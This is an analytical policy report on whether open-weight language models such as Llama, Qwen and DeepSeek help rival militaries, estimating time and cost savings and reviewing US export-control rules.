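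Abu Dhabi's Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence and the company G42 launched K2 Think, a reasoning model built on the Chinese model Qwen2.5-32B, in September 2025. Within months the university had a second version, built on a base model it had pretrained itself, which it promoted as fully sovereign. Anysphere also used a Chinese base model to release a product, then trained its own once it had enough computing power. Saudi Arabia's ALLaM project started from the weights of Llama 2, an American model, and added training in Arabic.

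Governments in Asia differ over whether a national model may contain foreign weights. Singapore's national AI programme built a version of SEA-LION, its model for Southeast Asian languages, on Qwen3-32B, after basing earlier versions on models from Meta and Google. South Korea, by contrast, dropped the internet company Naver from its sovereign-model competition in January 2026, after Naver had used Qwen weights in the part of its system that processes images. Constantin reports that in India, the start-up Sarvam faced a backlash in November for reselling DeepSeek's models, because it had received backing to build a sovereign Indian one.

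### Military use in Russia, Iran and North Korea

The clearest public link between Russia's armed forces and a foreign open-weight model is LAMEHUG, a malware program that Ukraine's computer emergency response team, CERT-UA, described in July 2025. Attackers had emailed it to Ukrainian officials. LAMEHUG sent written instructions to Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, received computer commands in reply and executed them to collect documents and details of the machine. CERT-UA attributed the attack with moderate confidence to APT28, a hacking group that Western governments identify as a unit of Russian military intelligence.

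Qwen probably helped the attackers very little. A competent programmer needs only minutes to write commands that list a computer's files. The attackers may have wanted mainly to test the technique, or to keep recognisable commands out of the program, where antivirus software might spot them. LAMEHUG reached Qwen through Hugging Face's online service, which could cut the attackers off. They could have avoided that risk by running the same weights on their own server.

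There seems to be no well-documented public case of Iran's or North Korea's armed forces building on an open-weight model. The better-known reports concern closed services. In January 2025, for example, Google said that government-backed hackers from both countries had used its Gemini model for research, writing and help with code. The lack of public cases is only weak evidence that neither military has built on open-weight models, because both countries reveal much less than China does about their military research and purchasing.

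The use of a Chinese model in an attack does not show that a state was behind it. The House committees describe breaches at several of South Korea's largest banks and other financial institutions in September and October 2026, in which the attacker used a Chinese open-source hacking tool powered by a DeepSeek model. North Korea has a long record of robbing banks, but criminals can download the same tool.

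### Defense Llama

The American military counterpart to ChatBIT is Defense Llama, a planning tool that Scale AI built on Meta's Llama 3 and announced in November 2024. Scale says it trained the model on a large dataset that included military doctrine, international humanitarian law and Pentagon policy. The company offered the tool only to government users. In this case, a military is using an open model from its own country.

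Scale's website showed an imaginary user asking which guided bombs an F-35B could use to destroy a reinforced concrete building while limiting collateral damage. The chatbot suggested three, weighing from 500 to 2,000 pounds. Weapons and targeting experts told The Intercept that the answer was useless. Trevor Ball, a former US Army bomb disposal technician, found errors in the weapons' names and pointed out that the US has no 500-pound penetrating bomb.

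The experts also objected to the question. It assumes a particular type of bomb, which rules out weapons that planners generally use to limit collateral damage, and gives no information about the building except that it is concrete. The chatbot answered a question that a trained planner would have challenged. N.R. Jenzen-Jones, who directs the consultancy Armament Research Services, thought the reply would be more dangerous for a user without expertise, who would be less likely to notice the mistakes. Wes Bryant, a retired Air Force targeting officer, said no American targeting unit was using a language model like this to choose weapons.

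Scale replied that the image was only meant to show that a customised model can respond to military questions, and that it was "ridiculous" to treat it as output from the deployed tool. Scale later added the caption "for demo purposes only". The objection is fair as regards the quality of the real product. When Scale privately demonstrated the same scenario to the news site DefenseScoop on launch day, the model gave a longer answer that raised several factors to consider. But Scale chose the example to advertise the model's military knowledge, and apparently nobody who checked it knew the weapons well enough to catch the errors. Scale did not say whether Pentagon staff were using the tool as the advertisement showed.

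The Pentagon did not depend on Llama for this kind of work. Scale had already put a language model on a classified network for the Army's XVIII Airborne Corps in 2023, and US Africa Command had bought access to OpenAI's services through Microsoft. The ChatBIT team could not have made a similar arrangement with an American company, so Llama's open weights mattered more to them than to Scale's customers.

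## How much time and money did open starting points save?

A team that downloads a trained model avoids the cost of pretraining one. That cost was at least $160,000 for the model behind ChatBIT and $14–19 million for the Llama model inside "DeepSeek-70B". The time savings were small, because comparable Chinese models appeared within months, and in one case on the same day. The best estimate is that neither project saved any time, with upper limits of about five months for ChatBIT and three months for DeepSeek-70B. DeepSeek's own V3 and R1 were not built from another model's weights, so the savings are harder to estimate.

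### Two measures of the saving

The gross saving is the pretraining that the user did not have to do. During training, a model performs about two arithmetic operations per parameter for each token, one multiplication and one addition, to make its prediction. Working out how to correct the weights takes about four more. A model with N parameters and D training tokens therefore needs about

C = 6 × N × D

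operations. *UberWeb* (2026), a paper on multilingual training data, uses this standard rule to compare open models. For a mixture of experts, N includes only the parameters that each token passes through.

The table applies the rule to models relevant to this report. The GPU-hours come from the developers. *Buy versus Build an LLM* (2026), a guide for governments, compiles the figures for the Swiss model Apertus and Singapore's SEA-LION.

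| Model | Parameters used per token | Training tokens | Operations | Reported GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-13B | 13 billion | 1.0 trillion | 7.8 × 10^22 | 135,168 (A100) |
| Llama 2 13B | 13 billion | 2.0 trillion | 1.6 × 10^23 | 368,640 (A100) |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 70 billion | about 15 trillion | 6.3 × 10^24 | 7.0 million (H100) |
| Apertus-70B | 70 billion | about 15 trillion | 6.3 × 10^24 | about 6 million (H200) |
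| DeepSeek-V3, pretraining | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10^24 | 2.664 million (H800) |
| SEA-LION 70B, continued from Llama | 70 billion | 0.2 trillion | 8.4 × 10^22 | 76,160 (H100 and H200) |

The last row shows a gross saving. Singapore's team started from a Llama model and used about 1% of the GPU-hours that the Swiss team needed to train a model of the same size from scratch.

The rule also helps catch errors. *Buy versus Build an LLM* lists 1,350 H100 GPU-hours for further training of a smaller SEA-LION model, with 9 billion parameters, on about 200 billion tokens. At that figure, each chip would have had to perform 2.2 quadrillion operations a second, more than twice an H100's top speed in ordinary 16-bit arithmetic. The team used eight chips, so 1,350 is probably the number of elapsed hours, which would make the total 10,800 GPU-hours.

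GPU-hours are more reliable than dollar figures. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) used a scaling formula to predict that DeepSeek-V3 would take about 2.5 million GPU-hours, 10% less than the 2.788 million DeepSeek reported for the full run. The small gap offers some reassurance about DeepSeek's numbers, which *Rethinking LLM Advancement* notes people have doubted. But the first paper's cost estimate was $2.9 million, about half of DeepSeek's $5.576 million, mainly because it assumed cheaper computing.

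The counterfactual speed-up depends on what the user would have done without the release. We can write it as

speed-up = W + E,

where W is how long the user would have waited for a substitute and E is the extra time needed to make that substitute work equally well. If a substitute was already available when the project began, W is zero. E can be negative, because the substitute may be better for the job than the model the team chose. The saving in money works the same way. A user who could have downloaded a different model for free saves only the difference in the cost of adapting and running it.

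We can't add up gross savings across users. If ten Chinese institutes each download LLaMA-13B, they don't necessarily avoid ten pretraining runs, because without LLaMA they could all have used one Chinese base model.

### ChatBIT

The hourly price of an A100 chip varies considerably. *Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning* (2026) cites a project that reported spending about $4,500 on 3,800 A100-hours, or $1.18 an hour. *A Comprehensive Overview of Large Language Models* puts the cost of training LLaMA-65B at $4.12 million for 2,048 chips over 504 hours, or $3.99 an hour. At these prices, LLaMA-13B's 135,168 hours would cost between $160,000 and $540,000. If the ChatBIT team's base was Llama 2 instead, the range is $440,000 to $1.5 million.

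These figures cover only the final training run. Touvron and colleagues estimate that developing the whole LLaMA family took 2,048 A100s about five months and used 2,638 megawatt-hours of electricity. At the power consumption they assume, that much electricity corresponds to about 6.0 million GPU-hours. The final runs for all four model sizes used 1.77 million of those hours, or 30%. If a proportional share of the remaining hours is attributed to LLaMA-13B, its full cost was about $0.5–1.8 million.

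The ChatBIT team very likely would not have spent this money. Without LLaMA, it would almost certainly have downloaded another model. Meta's cluster could complete the final run in 66 hours, but a university group with sixteen A100s would have needed 352 days, assuming nothing went wrong. The team had a grant from a municipal science foundation and planned to fine-tune a model on 100,000 dialogues.

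Chinese alternatives to LLaMA existed from the start. In Touvron and colleagues' results, GLM, a 2022 open model from Tsinghua University and Zhipu, scored 44.8% on the MMLU exam questions, just behind LLaMA-13B's 46.9%. But GLM was about ten times larger, so it would have been much more expensive to fine-tune and run. The same developers released ChatGLM-6B in March 2023, a few weeks after LLaMA. It had less than half as many parameters as LLaMA-13B. Still, a NORINCO academy later chose a ChatGLM model for a far more ambitious intelligence system than ChatBIT.

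The first close match was Baichuan-13B, which the Beijing start-up Baichuan released in July 2023, less than five months after LLaMA. According to Baichuan Intelligence's *Baichuan-13B-Base*, the model has 13.3 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, 40% more than LLaMA-13B. In the company's tests, it scored 51.6 on MMLU, compared with 46.3 for LLaMA-13B, and 52.4 on C-Eval, a set of Chinese exam questions, compared with 28.5. Guessing among C-Eval's four options would score about 25, so LLaMA-13B did little better than chance on the Chinese questions.

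Further training on Chinese text did little to improve LLaMA's Chinese. In Baichuan Intelligence's table, Chinese-LLaMA-Plus-13B, a derivative trained this way, scored 32.1 on C-Eval, a Chinese-language test, only 3.6 points more than the original. Its score on MMLU, an English-language test, fell by seven points. A team that wanted a chatbot for Chinese officers would probably have done better with Baichuan, so E may well have been negative.

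LLaMA had a real advantage in the spring of 2023. Fudan University built its MOSS model on CodeGen, an open programming model from the American company Salesforce, and trained it further on Chinese and English text. In Baichuan's tests, MOSS's 16-billion-parameter base model scored 23.6 on MMLU and 27.4 on C-Eval, about the same as guessing. A team that couldn't use LLaMA and picked a weak alternative could have wasted months.

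We don't know when the ChatBIT team started work. Its paper appeared in June 2024, eleven months after Baichuan-13B. Cheung gives a date of March 2024, which would still leave eight months. The team could have fine-tuned Baichuan in that time. LMSYS had spent only about $300 training Vicuna on a similar number of conversations.

The speed-up was therefore between zero and about five months, most likely zero. The upper limit assumes that the team began the day LLaMA came out and that ChatGLM would not have been good enough. If the team built on Llama 2, it saved no time, because Baichuan-13B came out within days of it. AI Business' *Baichuan-13B* points out that Baichuan did not compare the two models. Llama 2 13B was slightly better on MMLU, but the Chinese-language scores Alibaba later reported for it were well below Baichuan's.

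The five-month limit would be too low if Baichuan needed LLaMA to build its own model. Baichuan-13B has the same width, number of layers and number of attention heads as LLaMA-13B, so the company probably followed Meta's paper, which it could have done without the weights. If Meta had withheld the paper too, Baichuan might have taken longer, but the model card doesn't contain enough information to estimate how much longer.

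Three records would narrow the range: the grant application, the date the team downloaded LLaMA, and notes on any other base models it tried. Someone with the 100,000 dialogues could get better evidence by fine-tuning LLaMA-13B, ChatGLM and Baichuan-13B on them and having Chinese-speaking analysts grade the answers without knowing which model wrote them.

### The Llama model inside "DeepSeek-70B"

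Meta reports that training Llama 3.3 70B took 7.0 million H100-hours, two and a half times the GPU-hours DeepSeek reports for V3, a much larger model. V3 took fewer mainly because it uses fewer parameters for each token, but also because DeepSeek did much of the training in 8-bit arithmetic, which is faster.

The 7.0 million hours were probably for training the earlier Llama 3.1 70B, from which Meta made Llama 3.3, because the model card also gives a cumulative total of 39.3 million hours, which fits the three models in the Llama 3.1 family. If so, the 7.0 million hours leave out some of the later tuning. The figure is still a sensible estimate for pretraining, as the Swiss team needed about 6 million hours for a model of the same size.

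At DeepSeek's assumed price of $2 an hour, 7.0 million chip-hours cost $14 million. At the April 2026 H100 prices in *Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning*, $2.49 to $2.69 an hour, they cost $17–19 million. The chip time may have mattered more to DeepSeek than the money. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* quotes its chief executive as saying that "money has never been the problem for us" and that the real difficulty was the ban on advanced chips. Even if DeepSeek's chips had been as fast as Meta's H100s, its cluster of 2,048 would have needed 142 days to repeat the training.

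Measured in GPU-hours, Meta did nearly all the training behind the finished model. DeepSeek's final training of the student would have taken at most about 3,800 GPU-hours, less than 0.1% of Meta's total. But on the same day, DeepSeek also published a student built on Qwen2.5-32B that performed about as well.

The Llama student's clearest advantage was 3.1 points on GPQA Diamond, or about six of the test's 198 science questions. *DeepSeek-R1* also reports that Llama led Qwen by one question on the 2024 AIME, 86.7% to 83.3%, when each student's most common answer from 64 attempts at each question counted. But Qwen had the higher programming-contest rating, 1691 to Llama's 1633. Under the usual chess-style formula, that 58-point lead means Qwen would be expected to beat Llama about 58% of the time.

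The PLA laboratory that requested "DeepSeek-70B" in May 2025 hardly needed to look for a substitute, because it also requested Qwen-32B in the same notice. The larger, Llama-based model may have been better at the electromagnetic and infrared modelling that the laboratory had in mind, which none of DeepSeek's tests measures. If the laboratory only wanted to run a model and not retrain it, it could also have used the full R1, which was stronger than any of the smaller models distilled from it. R1 takes up about 671 gigabytes at 8 bits per parameter, and the sixteen H100s in the request had 1,280 gigabytes of memory between them.

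The laboratory therefore most likely gained no time. A user who needed the last few points on science questions and could not run R1 might have had to wait about three months for Alibaba's Qwen3 models, which were released in April 2025, before the laboratory published its request. This estimate of zero to three months assumes that Qwen2.5 would have been equally good without earlier foreign releases, and that the laboratory could adapt either model with similar effort.

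Researchers could settle most of this with the laboratory's own records. The technical requirements might include its reasons for wanting two models, and an award notice would show whether it got the chips. Its test results on sensor data would be the most useful, because they would show whether the 70-billion-parameter model did anything the smaller one could not.

### DeepSeek-V3 and R1

DeepSeek trained V3 from random weights and built R1 on V3, so the 6ND rule gives a gross saving of zero. DeepSeek may still have saved time by learning from other developers' experiments. Its first general language models, released in November 2023, largely followed Llama's design, much of which DeepSeek then replaced in V2.

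Such copying could probably save at most what Meta itself spent on developing LLaMA, apart from the final training runs. That was about 4.2 million A100-hours, worth $5–17 million at the two prices used above. On 2,048 chips, the final runs would take 36 days of the project's five months, so the rest of the work took just under four months. A laboratory that copied the finished design and needed no experiments would have saved that much time, or over a year if it had a quarter as many chips.

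The real saving was probably much smaller. DeepSeek ran its own experiments to choose the learning rate and batch size, and it could have found the parts of Llama's design in earlier research papers. Some of Meta's 4.2 million hours must have gone on testing data and recovering from faults, which every developer has to do for itself. A reasonable estimate is that DeepSeek saved between almost no time and about four months, if it had a cluster like Meta's.

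Most of that saving would also have come in 2023, so it brought V3 forward only if later work had to wait for DeepSeek's first models. If one group of engineers was already designing V2 while another trained the Llama-like models, a delay to the second group might not have delayed V3. But DeepSeek's staff may have learned how to run a large training job by training the Llama-like models, in which case all the later work depended on them.

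In research like DeepSeek's work on R1, the final training runs account for little of the cost. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero for 198 hours on 512 H800 chips and R1 for about 80 hours on the same number, less than twelve days in all. *DeepSeek-R1* says that the company first tried the approach on a model with about 30 billion parameters, using older A100 chips, but doesn't say how long those trials took or how many other ideas failed.

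DeepSeek gave other developers a more obvious saving than Llama gave DeepSeek. A laboratory that downloads V3's base model avoids about 95% of the GPU-hours that went into R1, and it can find the next steps in DeepSeek's paper. American laboratories could do this as easily as Chinese ones.

Outsiders would need DeepSeek's experiment logs from 2023 to narrow this range. They could then see which settings the company copied, which it tested, and whether work on V2 was waiting for the results. Dated design documents and accounts from former staff would also help, although people tend to remember their own ideas more clearly than borrowed ones.

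### What the arithmetic leaves out

Starting from a downloaded model that is known to work avoids the risk of a failed pretraining run. If each attempt costs $500,000 and has a 50% chance of producing a usable model, a team that keeps trying until it succeeds should expect to spend $1 million. An inexperienced team's first attempt is the most likely to fail. The gross saving in GPU-hours therefore understates the value of a good base model to a small institute, probably by more than it does for DeepSeek.

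Staff also learn by working with an open model. For example, Geng Guotong of the ChatBIT team was later the first-named inventor on a patent application that cites five model families, including Llama. Someone who has learned to prepare data and run LoRA on one of these can switch to another in days or weeks. The same person could have learned on ChatGLM, so Llama itself again saved the time until a good enough alternative appeared, plus any time saved because it was easier to learn on.

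Software is the best candidate for that second part. When many developers use a model, they write programs to compress it, fine-tune it and run it on cheap hardware. The user who asked 01.AI to rename two components of Yi-34B wanted to use software written for Llama 2. A team that chose a less popular model in 2023 might have had to write some of these tools itself. Chinese developers soon reduced this advantage. Baichuan, for example, published compressed versions of its 13-billion-parameter model that could run on an Nvidia 3090, a chip for gaming computers.

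Open models also let many more groups experiment. Few military institutes would spend half a million dollars to find out whether a chatbot can help intelligence analysts, but almost any could spend a few hundred. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each project has a 5% chance of finding something useful. Twenty projects would then have a 64% chance of at least one success. This extra experimentation could be the most important effect of open weights on a large military, and none of the three estimates includes it. However, it depends on having some good free model, not on any particular release, and by late 2023 the PLA's researchers could have run all twenty projects on Chinese models.

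### What others have estimated

The two most useful accounts of the military cases don't estimate the speed-up. Cheung writes that LoRA allowed Chinese researchers to avoid retraining an entire model, which "could be time-consuming and expensive". This describes the gross saving, and Cheung doesn't compare Llama with a Chinese base model. McFaul and Bresnick argue that slowing China's leading AI companies would also slow the PLA, because it uses their models. Their argument is about access to chips, and they warn that procurement documents cannot support comprehensive claims about how far the PLA has adopted AI.

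The other available figures measure slightly different things. Commey uses a wait of about a year as an illustration, which is more than twice the longest wait that seems plausible for ChatBIT. Robinson's estimate for Composer 2 is a share of the gross cost. DoorDash's six months is the time needed to replace a model already in use.

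## Would keeping general models closed have held rival programs back?

Closing Meta's models in 2023 would probably have delayed Chinese developers by a few months at most. Closing American models today would hardly delay them, because the strongest open models are now Chinese. A joint limit by Washington and Beijing would affect many more users, but the PLA could still get closed models from Chinese companies.

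### The case for closing them

Some of the people who make the best arguments for restricting open-weight models do not call for restricting them. In a July 2026 post for Anthropic, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, warns that nobody can withdraw weights after their release, and that it is very difficult to put guardrails on them or monitor their use. But he rejects a ban on open-weight models and wants governments to require safety tests for every sufficiently capable model, open or closed.

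Being unable to withdraw published weights matters most when a developer misjudges a model. Meta can still release a harmless model after keeping it closed for a year, but it can't take back the weights of a published model that turns out to have military value. Other developers can also change what a released model can do. Meta published Llama 3.3 70B in December 2024, and within seven weeks DeepSeek had trained it to reason at length and published the result, which very probably reached a PLA hospital. Meta's licence doesn't solve this problem, since the ChatBIT team ignored its ban on military use.

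Open weights can also undercut American controls on chips. *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the US telecommunications agency NTIA, explains that a rival with an American model can match its performance while investing less in hardware. Meta reports that training Llama 3.3 70B took 7.0 million chip-hours, which would have taken about 50 years on the sixteen H100s that a PLA laboratory requested in 2025. With the published weights, the laboratory could start work as soon as the chips arrived.

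A general-purpose base model can also be adapted to almost any use. Developers have used Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models for a Russian bank's language model, an Emirati reasoning model and the LAMEHUG malware. NTIA's list of possible military uses for open models includes signal detection, target recognition, combat simulation and drone swarms. Each gain may be small, but gains can add up across a large military's many units. If, to use invented numbers, a free base model saved one engineer a month of work on each of 1,000 projects, the total saving would be about 83 years of work, even if no single project looked important.

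CNAS's *Red Lines* (2026) argues that Washington should judge Chinese AI by what it can do, not only by how far it trails American AI. By that standard, an open model that helps PLA analysts translate documents is a gain for China even if American analysts have a better one.

These arguments show that open models help a rival, but not that the rival would have lacked similar help if those models had been closed. The 83 years in the example shrink to almost nothing if the same engineers could have downloaded a Chinese model instead. NTIA described the extra risk from open models in military and intelligence research as "unknown", and thought the trade-off between using open models and relying on domestic research would vary by country.

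### The case for leaving them open

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, argued in a July 2024 essay, *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward*, that closing American models would not keep them from China, because America's adversaries are good at espionage and a model fits on a thumb drive. In his view, start-ups, universities and small businesses would lose access instead.

Zuckerberg was roughly right about how little storage a model needs. The largest model that Meta released alongside his essay, Llama 3.1 405B, takes up 810 gigabytes at 16 bits per parameter. Getting access to the file is harder. Anthropic accuses operators of collecting Claude's answers for Alibaba, and they would have had little reason to do so if they already had Claude's weights. If the accusation is right, it suggests that theft, though possible, is harder than the essay implied.

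Meta's first Llama release is a better example of restricted access failing. In February 2023, Meta sent the weights of the original LLaMA only to researchers who applied for them. About a week later, someone posted them publicly online. The ChatBIT team almost certainly used a model from this family, although it could have applied for access like everyone else. The leak is strong evidence against a middle tier in which approved outsiders receive the weights. It is weak evidence about how well OpenAI or Anthropic can protect their models, because sending a file to many universities is much riskier than keeping it on a company's own servers.

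The claim that substitutes exist is easier to check. NTIA's *Risks and Benefits of Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* collects estimates from 2024 of how long open models took to match closed ones. The Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, put the lag at about a year and a half, and the company Unlearn.AI at six months to a year. Stability AI, which publishes open models, wrote that Llama 2 70B rivalled GPT-3.5 after about eight months and that Falcon-180B, from an institute funded by the Abu Dhabi government, surpassed it after about ten. If Stability AI's figures are right, keeping Llama 2 closed would have delayed a free model of that quality by only about two months, though Falcon was more than twice the size and cost more to run.

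OpenAI published GPT-2's full weights nine months after announcing the model. Stability AI was therefore wrong to use the 28 months between GPT-2 and EleutherAI's open GPT-J as a measure of how far open models once lagged behind closed ones.

*Response to NTIA Request for Comment* (Withers, 2024) suggested that rising costs and secrecy might lengthen the lag. Costs did rise, but Chinese companies kept publishing, and most recent estimates put the lag at three to seven months.

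Keeping the weights closed also doesn't stop a rival from using the model. NTIA notes that hackers linked to foreign states used ChatGPT for cyber operations, although they could have used open models. OpenAI was at least able to disrupt those users.

Defenders of open weights also warn that if American developers stopped releasing them, the rest of the world would be left to build on Chinese models. CNAS (2024) made this argument when Chinese start-ups were only beginning to lead in open AI. Brookings now calls policies that hold back American open-weight developers the greatest potential threat to the country's lead in AI. In July 2026 more than 230 companies and organisations signed an open letter against "premature restrictions", Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). The signatories accept that developers lose control of published weights and that modified versions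 are hard to trace. Many of them sell chips, cloud services or products built on open models, so they have a commercial interest in open models, as Anthropic does in closed ones.

The law professor Sharma (2026), in *Open-Weight Diplomacy*, agrees that the field is worth contesting but thinks both camps focus too much on the weights. A country that downloads Qwen keeps its copy for good, so the file gives China little leverage. The leverage comes from the chips, cloud services and trained engineers around the model, and from the country's need for the next release. For now the dependence is shallow, since moving a Chinese model to American chips takes days and Southeast Asian projects have deliberately mixed American and Chinese bases. The harm from ceding the field would therefore build up over years, while closing an American model would probably delay a rival's military programs by months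 at best.

Zuckerberg said on a podcast in 2024 that it might not be safe to publish models after a significant change in their capabilities (Fortune, 2025). In August 2026 he wrote that restricting access to foreign open models would not be effective, and Meta said it would publish the weights of Muse Spark 1.2, its most advanced model on the market (Fortune, 2026).

### Four models under three rules

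Under tiered openness, some models stay closed and others don't, so the effect on a rival depends on where the rule draws the line. The table applies three simple versions to four models:

- The purpose rule closes every general-purpose model and leaves narrow ones open.
- The capability rule closes a model if tests show that it can give serious help with an attack, for example by building a complete cyber exploit by itself. This is close to what Özcan and colleagues propose, which is to base openness on a rigorous risk assessment.
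- The compute rule closes a model if its training took more than 10^26 operations, the threshold that the US government chose for closed weights in January 2025.

| Model | Purpose rule | Capability rule | Compute rule | Substitute if closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small vision model for a drone | Open | Open | Open | Yes, a team could train its own within a day |
| LLaMA-13B, ChatBIT's likely base | Closed | Open | Open | ChatGLM-6B within weeks, Baichuan-13B within five months |
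| DeepSeek's 70B reasoning model, built on Llama | Closed | Probably open | Open | DeepSeek's Qwen-32B model, on the same day |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Closed | Probably closed | Probably open | Zhipu's latest model, or Amazon's Ergo if all Chinese developers stopped publishing |

The purpose rule closes everything except the model closest to a weapon. In 2024, researchers at China's National University of Defense Technology shrank an image-processing model so that drones could analyse live video. There is no sign that they used an American release, but a similar team could start from any of many published image models. Closing those models would achieve very little, because a standard one, ResNet-50, takes about 3 × 10^18 operations to train, which a single A100 chip can do in about half a day.

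Only the purpose rule would have closed LLaMA-13B. The model was so weak that it would probably have passed any sensible test for dangerous capabilities. But a chatbot for intelligence analysts doesn't need dangerous capabilities, and neither does most of the work in the PLA's documented requests, such as translating documents and drafting medical records. A government that wants to deny a rival this kind of help has to close weak general models too, including those that students and small companies use.

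The 70B model shows why the timing of a test matters. A tester who examined Llama 3.3 before its release would have seen a model that had not yet learned to reason at length, an ability DeepSeek later added for a few thousand dollars of computing. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* addresses this problem by considering how dangerous a model would be after outsiders had retrained it. The outcome also depends on the threshold. A rule that closed any model near the frontier, dangerous or not, might have covered the 70B model because of its mathematics scores, but an American rule could have bound only Meta and not DeepSeek.

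The conclusion that Kimi K3.1 Pro can build complete exploits is inferred from a similar model, which Zhipu released in September 2026 and which could build them. Kimi came out a month later and leads the open models on general ability. If Moonshot alone had kept Kimi's weights closed, anyone who wanted to build exploits could have used Zhipu's model. If every Chinese developer had kept its weights closed, the best remaining open model would have been Ergo, which is 84 days further behind the frontier than Kimi.

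The compute rule probably leaves all four models open. Training Llama 3.3 70B took about 6.3 × 10^24 operations, one-sixteenth of the 10^26 threshold. Kimi K3 has three trillion parameters. If it uses about 3% of them for each token, as Kimi K2.5 does, Moonshot would have to train it on around 180 trillion tokens to reach the threshold. DeepSeek trained V4-Pro on 33 trillion tokens, and pretraining Kimi K3 on the same number would take about 1.8 × 10^25 operations. A threshold of 10^25, the level at which the European Union's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk, would then cover Kimi K3 but not Llama 3.3 70B.

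So no American rule in the table would have kept the PLA from an adequate model for long. The longest delay, five months until Baichuan-13B was released, would have come only from the rule that harmed ordinary users most.

### What Washington controlled and what it left alone

On 13 January 2025, a week before leaving office, the Biden administration became the first to put export controls on model weights, though only on closed ones. Exporters anywhere in the world would need a licence to transfer the weights of a model trained with more than 10^26 operations, and officials would refuse applications by default, according to the Trade Compliance Resource Hub (2025). The rule also covered some closed models that foreign companies had trained on chips made with American technology. The White House (2025) said that the rule did not "in any way inhibit" the publication of open weights, and the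 Commerce Department explained that the benefits of open models currently outweighed the risks.

The exemption made little difference at the time and would have mattered only for larger models in the future. Llama 3.1 405B, Meta's largest open model, took about 3.6 × 10^25 operations to train, roughly a third of the threshold, so Meta could have published it under the rule even without the exemption.

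A less noticed clause tied the controls on closed models to the progress of open ones. ArentFox Schiff's *The Parting Blow* explains that the rule did not cover a closed model trained with fewer operations than the most advanced published model. For example, if a Chinese company had published a model trained with 5 × 10^26 operations, American companies would not have needed a licence to export closed models trained with fewer. The drafters evidently saw little point in withholding a model when a rival could download a comparable one. However, the number of operations is only a rough guide to whether two models are comparable.

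The rule was never really tested. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* records that the Trump administration began to withdraw it on 13 May 2025, two days before its licence requirements took effect, and told officials not to enforce it. In its AI Action Plan, published that July, the administration left the choice between open and closed release to the developer and said the government should support American open models. It also told agencies to assess the security risks of Chinese frontier models and enforce chip controls more strictly, as CNAS notes.

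In June 2026 the Commerce Department restricted two closed models, Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Lawfare describes this as the first time the United States had applied export controls to an AI model instead of the chips that train it. The next day Zhipu released GLM-5.2 under the permissive MIT licence and advertised it as available across borders. GLM-5.2 was months behind the American frontier, so it could not fully replace the restricted models. Washington later removed the controls, according to FDD's *Beijing Grapples With Controlling Its Domestic AI Sector* (2026).

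Since then, most of the argument in Washington has been about whether Americans should use Chinese models. Sharma reports that after Moonshot published Kimi K3 in July, the administration considered putting the company on the Entity List, a trade blacklist, and making American companies liable for hosting Chinese models. By mid-October it had not listed any of the Chinese open-weight developers over distillation, according to *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models—Yet It Is Taking Action* (Zhou, 2026). A listing might not have stopped further releases, because the Entity List restricts what a company can buy from American suppliers but not what it can post online. The Commerce Department had listed Zhipu in January 2025 for other reasons, and Zhipu kept publishing stronger models.

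A ban on American use of Chinese models would not hold back the PLA. It might hurt the Chinese developers' finances a little, but American companies such as Airbnb can run the weights without paying them. Amodei similarly notes that the people most likely to misuse a model are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses.

Congress has acted only through the government's own purchases, for example by ordering the Pentagon in December 2025 to remove DeepSeek's models from its systems within 30 days. A broader ban could fail in court. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, observes that it is unclear whether weights count as speech, which the US Constitution protects. A licence requirement for publishing weights would face the same problem. It would also force developers to check the identity of everyone who downloaded a model, which, as Just Security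 points out, would destroy open access.

American companies therefore remain free to publish their models. Hess (2026), in *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review*, reports that the administration exempted American open-weight models from its voluntary safety review of new frontier models. If so, the government may examine a closed model before release but not an equally capable open one, even though the closed model is the one it could still restrict afterwards. The exemption makes sense as industrial policy, since the administration wants American open models to compete with Chinese ones, but much less sense as a way to limit what rivals gain.

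### Closing models in 2023 and closing them now

Closing a model delays rival programs until a developer not covered by the rule publishes an equally good one. In 2023 most of the leading open models were American. As late as 2024, NTIA wrote that many of them were more advanced than most closed models from other countries. Closing them would have removed models that a Chinese institute could not easily replace at first.

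Keeping general models closed would have caused only a short delay. ChatBIT's developers would have waited five months at most, and probably not at all. DeepSeek would have waited about four months at most, and only if Meta had withheld its papers as well as its weights, because DeepSeek copied Llama's design, not its parameters. Falcon and other non-American releases would have partly replaced the withheld models.

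If closing general models in 2023 had delayed Chinese laboratories by four or five months, the delay probably would not have lasted. DeepSeek soon replaced most of Llama's design, and a laboratory that had lost four months could have made up some of the time by copying whatever had worked for others. Restriction advocates can reply that four or five months is about as long as China's whole lag today, so a delay that carried over in full to every later Chinese model would have roughly doubled the American lead.

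Chinese open models are now better than American ones. If Amazon withdrew Ergo, the best American open model, the PLA could replace it with a better Chinese one. Keeping American models closed would begin to matter again if Meta or another American company published a model well ahead of the Chinese ones, or if Chinese companies stopped publishing theirs. Stanford HAI cautions that Beijing's support for open models may not continue.

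Closure also can't affect models already released. If every developer stopped releasing weights tomorrow, the PLA would still have DeepSeek V4, Kimi K3.1 Pro and Zhipu's latest model, which are more than good enough for most of the work in its tenders. Only tasks that need newer models would suffer. After a year without releases, the best open model would be about fifteen months behind the frontier instead of three, though users could narrow that gap by training it further. The longer lag could matter a great deal for cyber operations but very little for medical records.

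This is why Amodei thinks restricting chips matters more than restricting weights. He argues that China can't build stronger models than the United States without American chips, and that whether China publishes its models makes no difference to the military threat. Another article in Just Security, from August 2026, doubts that export controls can still decide who leads in AI when open models spread new techniques around the world, but accepts that they may delay rivals. On the narrower question of slowing the PLA, Amodei has the better argument. A shortage of chips makes it harder for Chinese companies to train their next model, whereas closing American weights only denies them models weaker than those they already have.

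### What a joint limit would change

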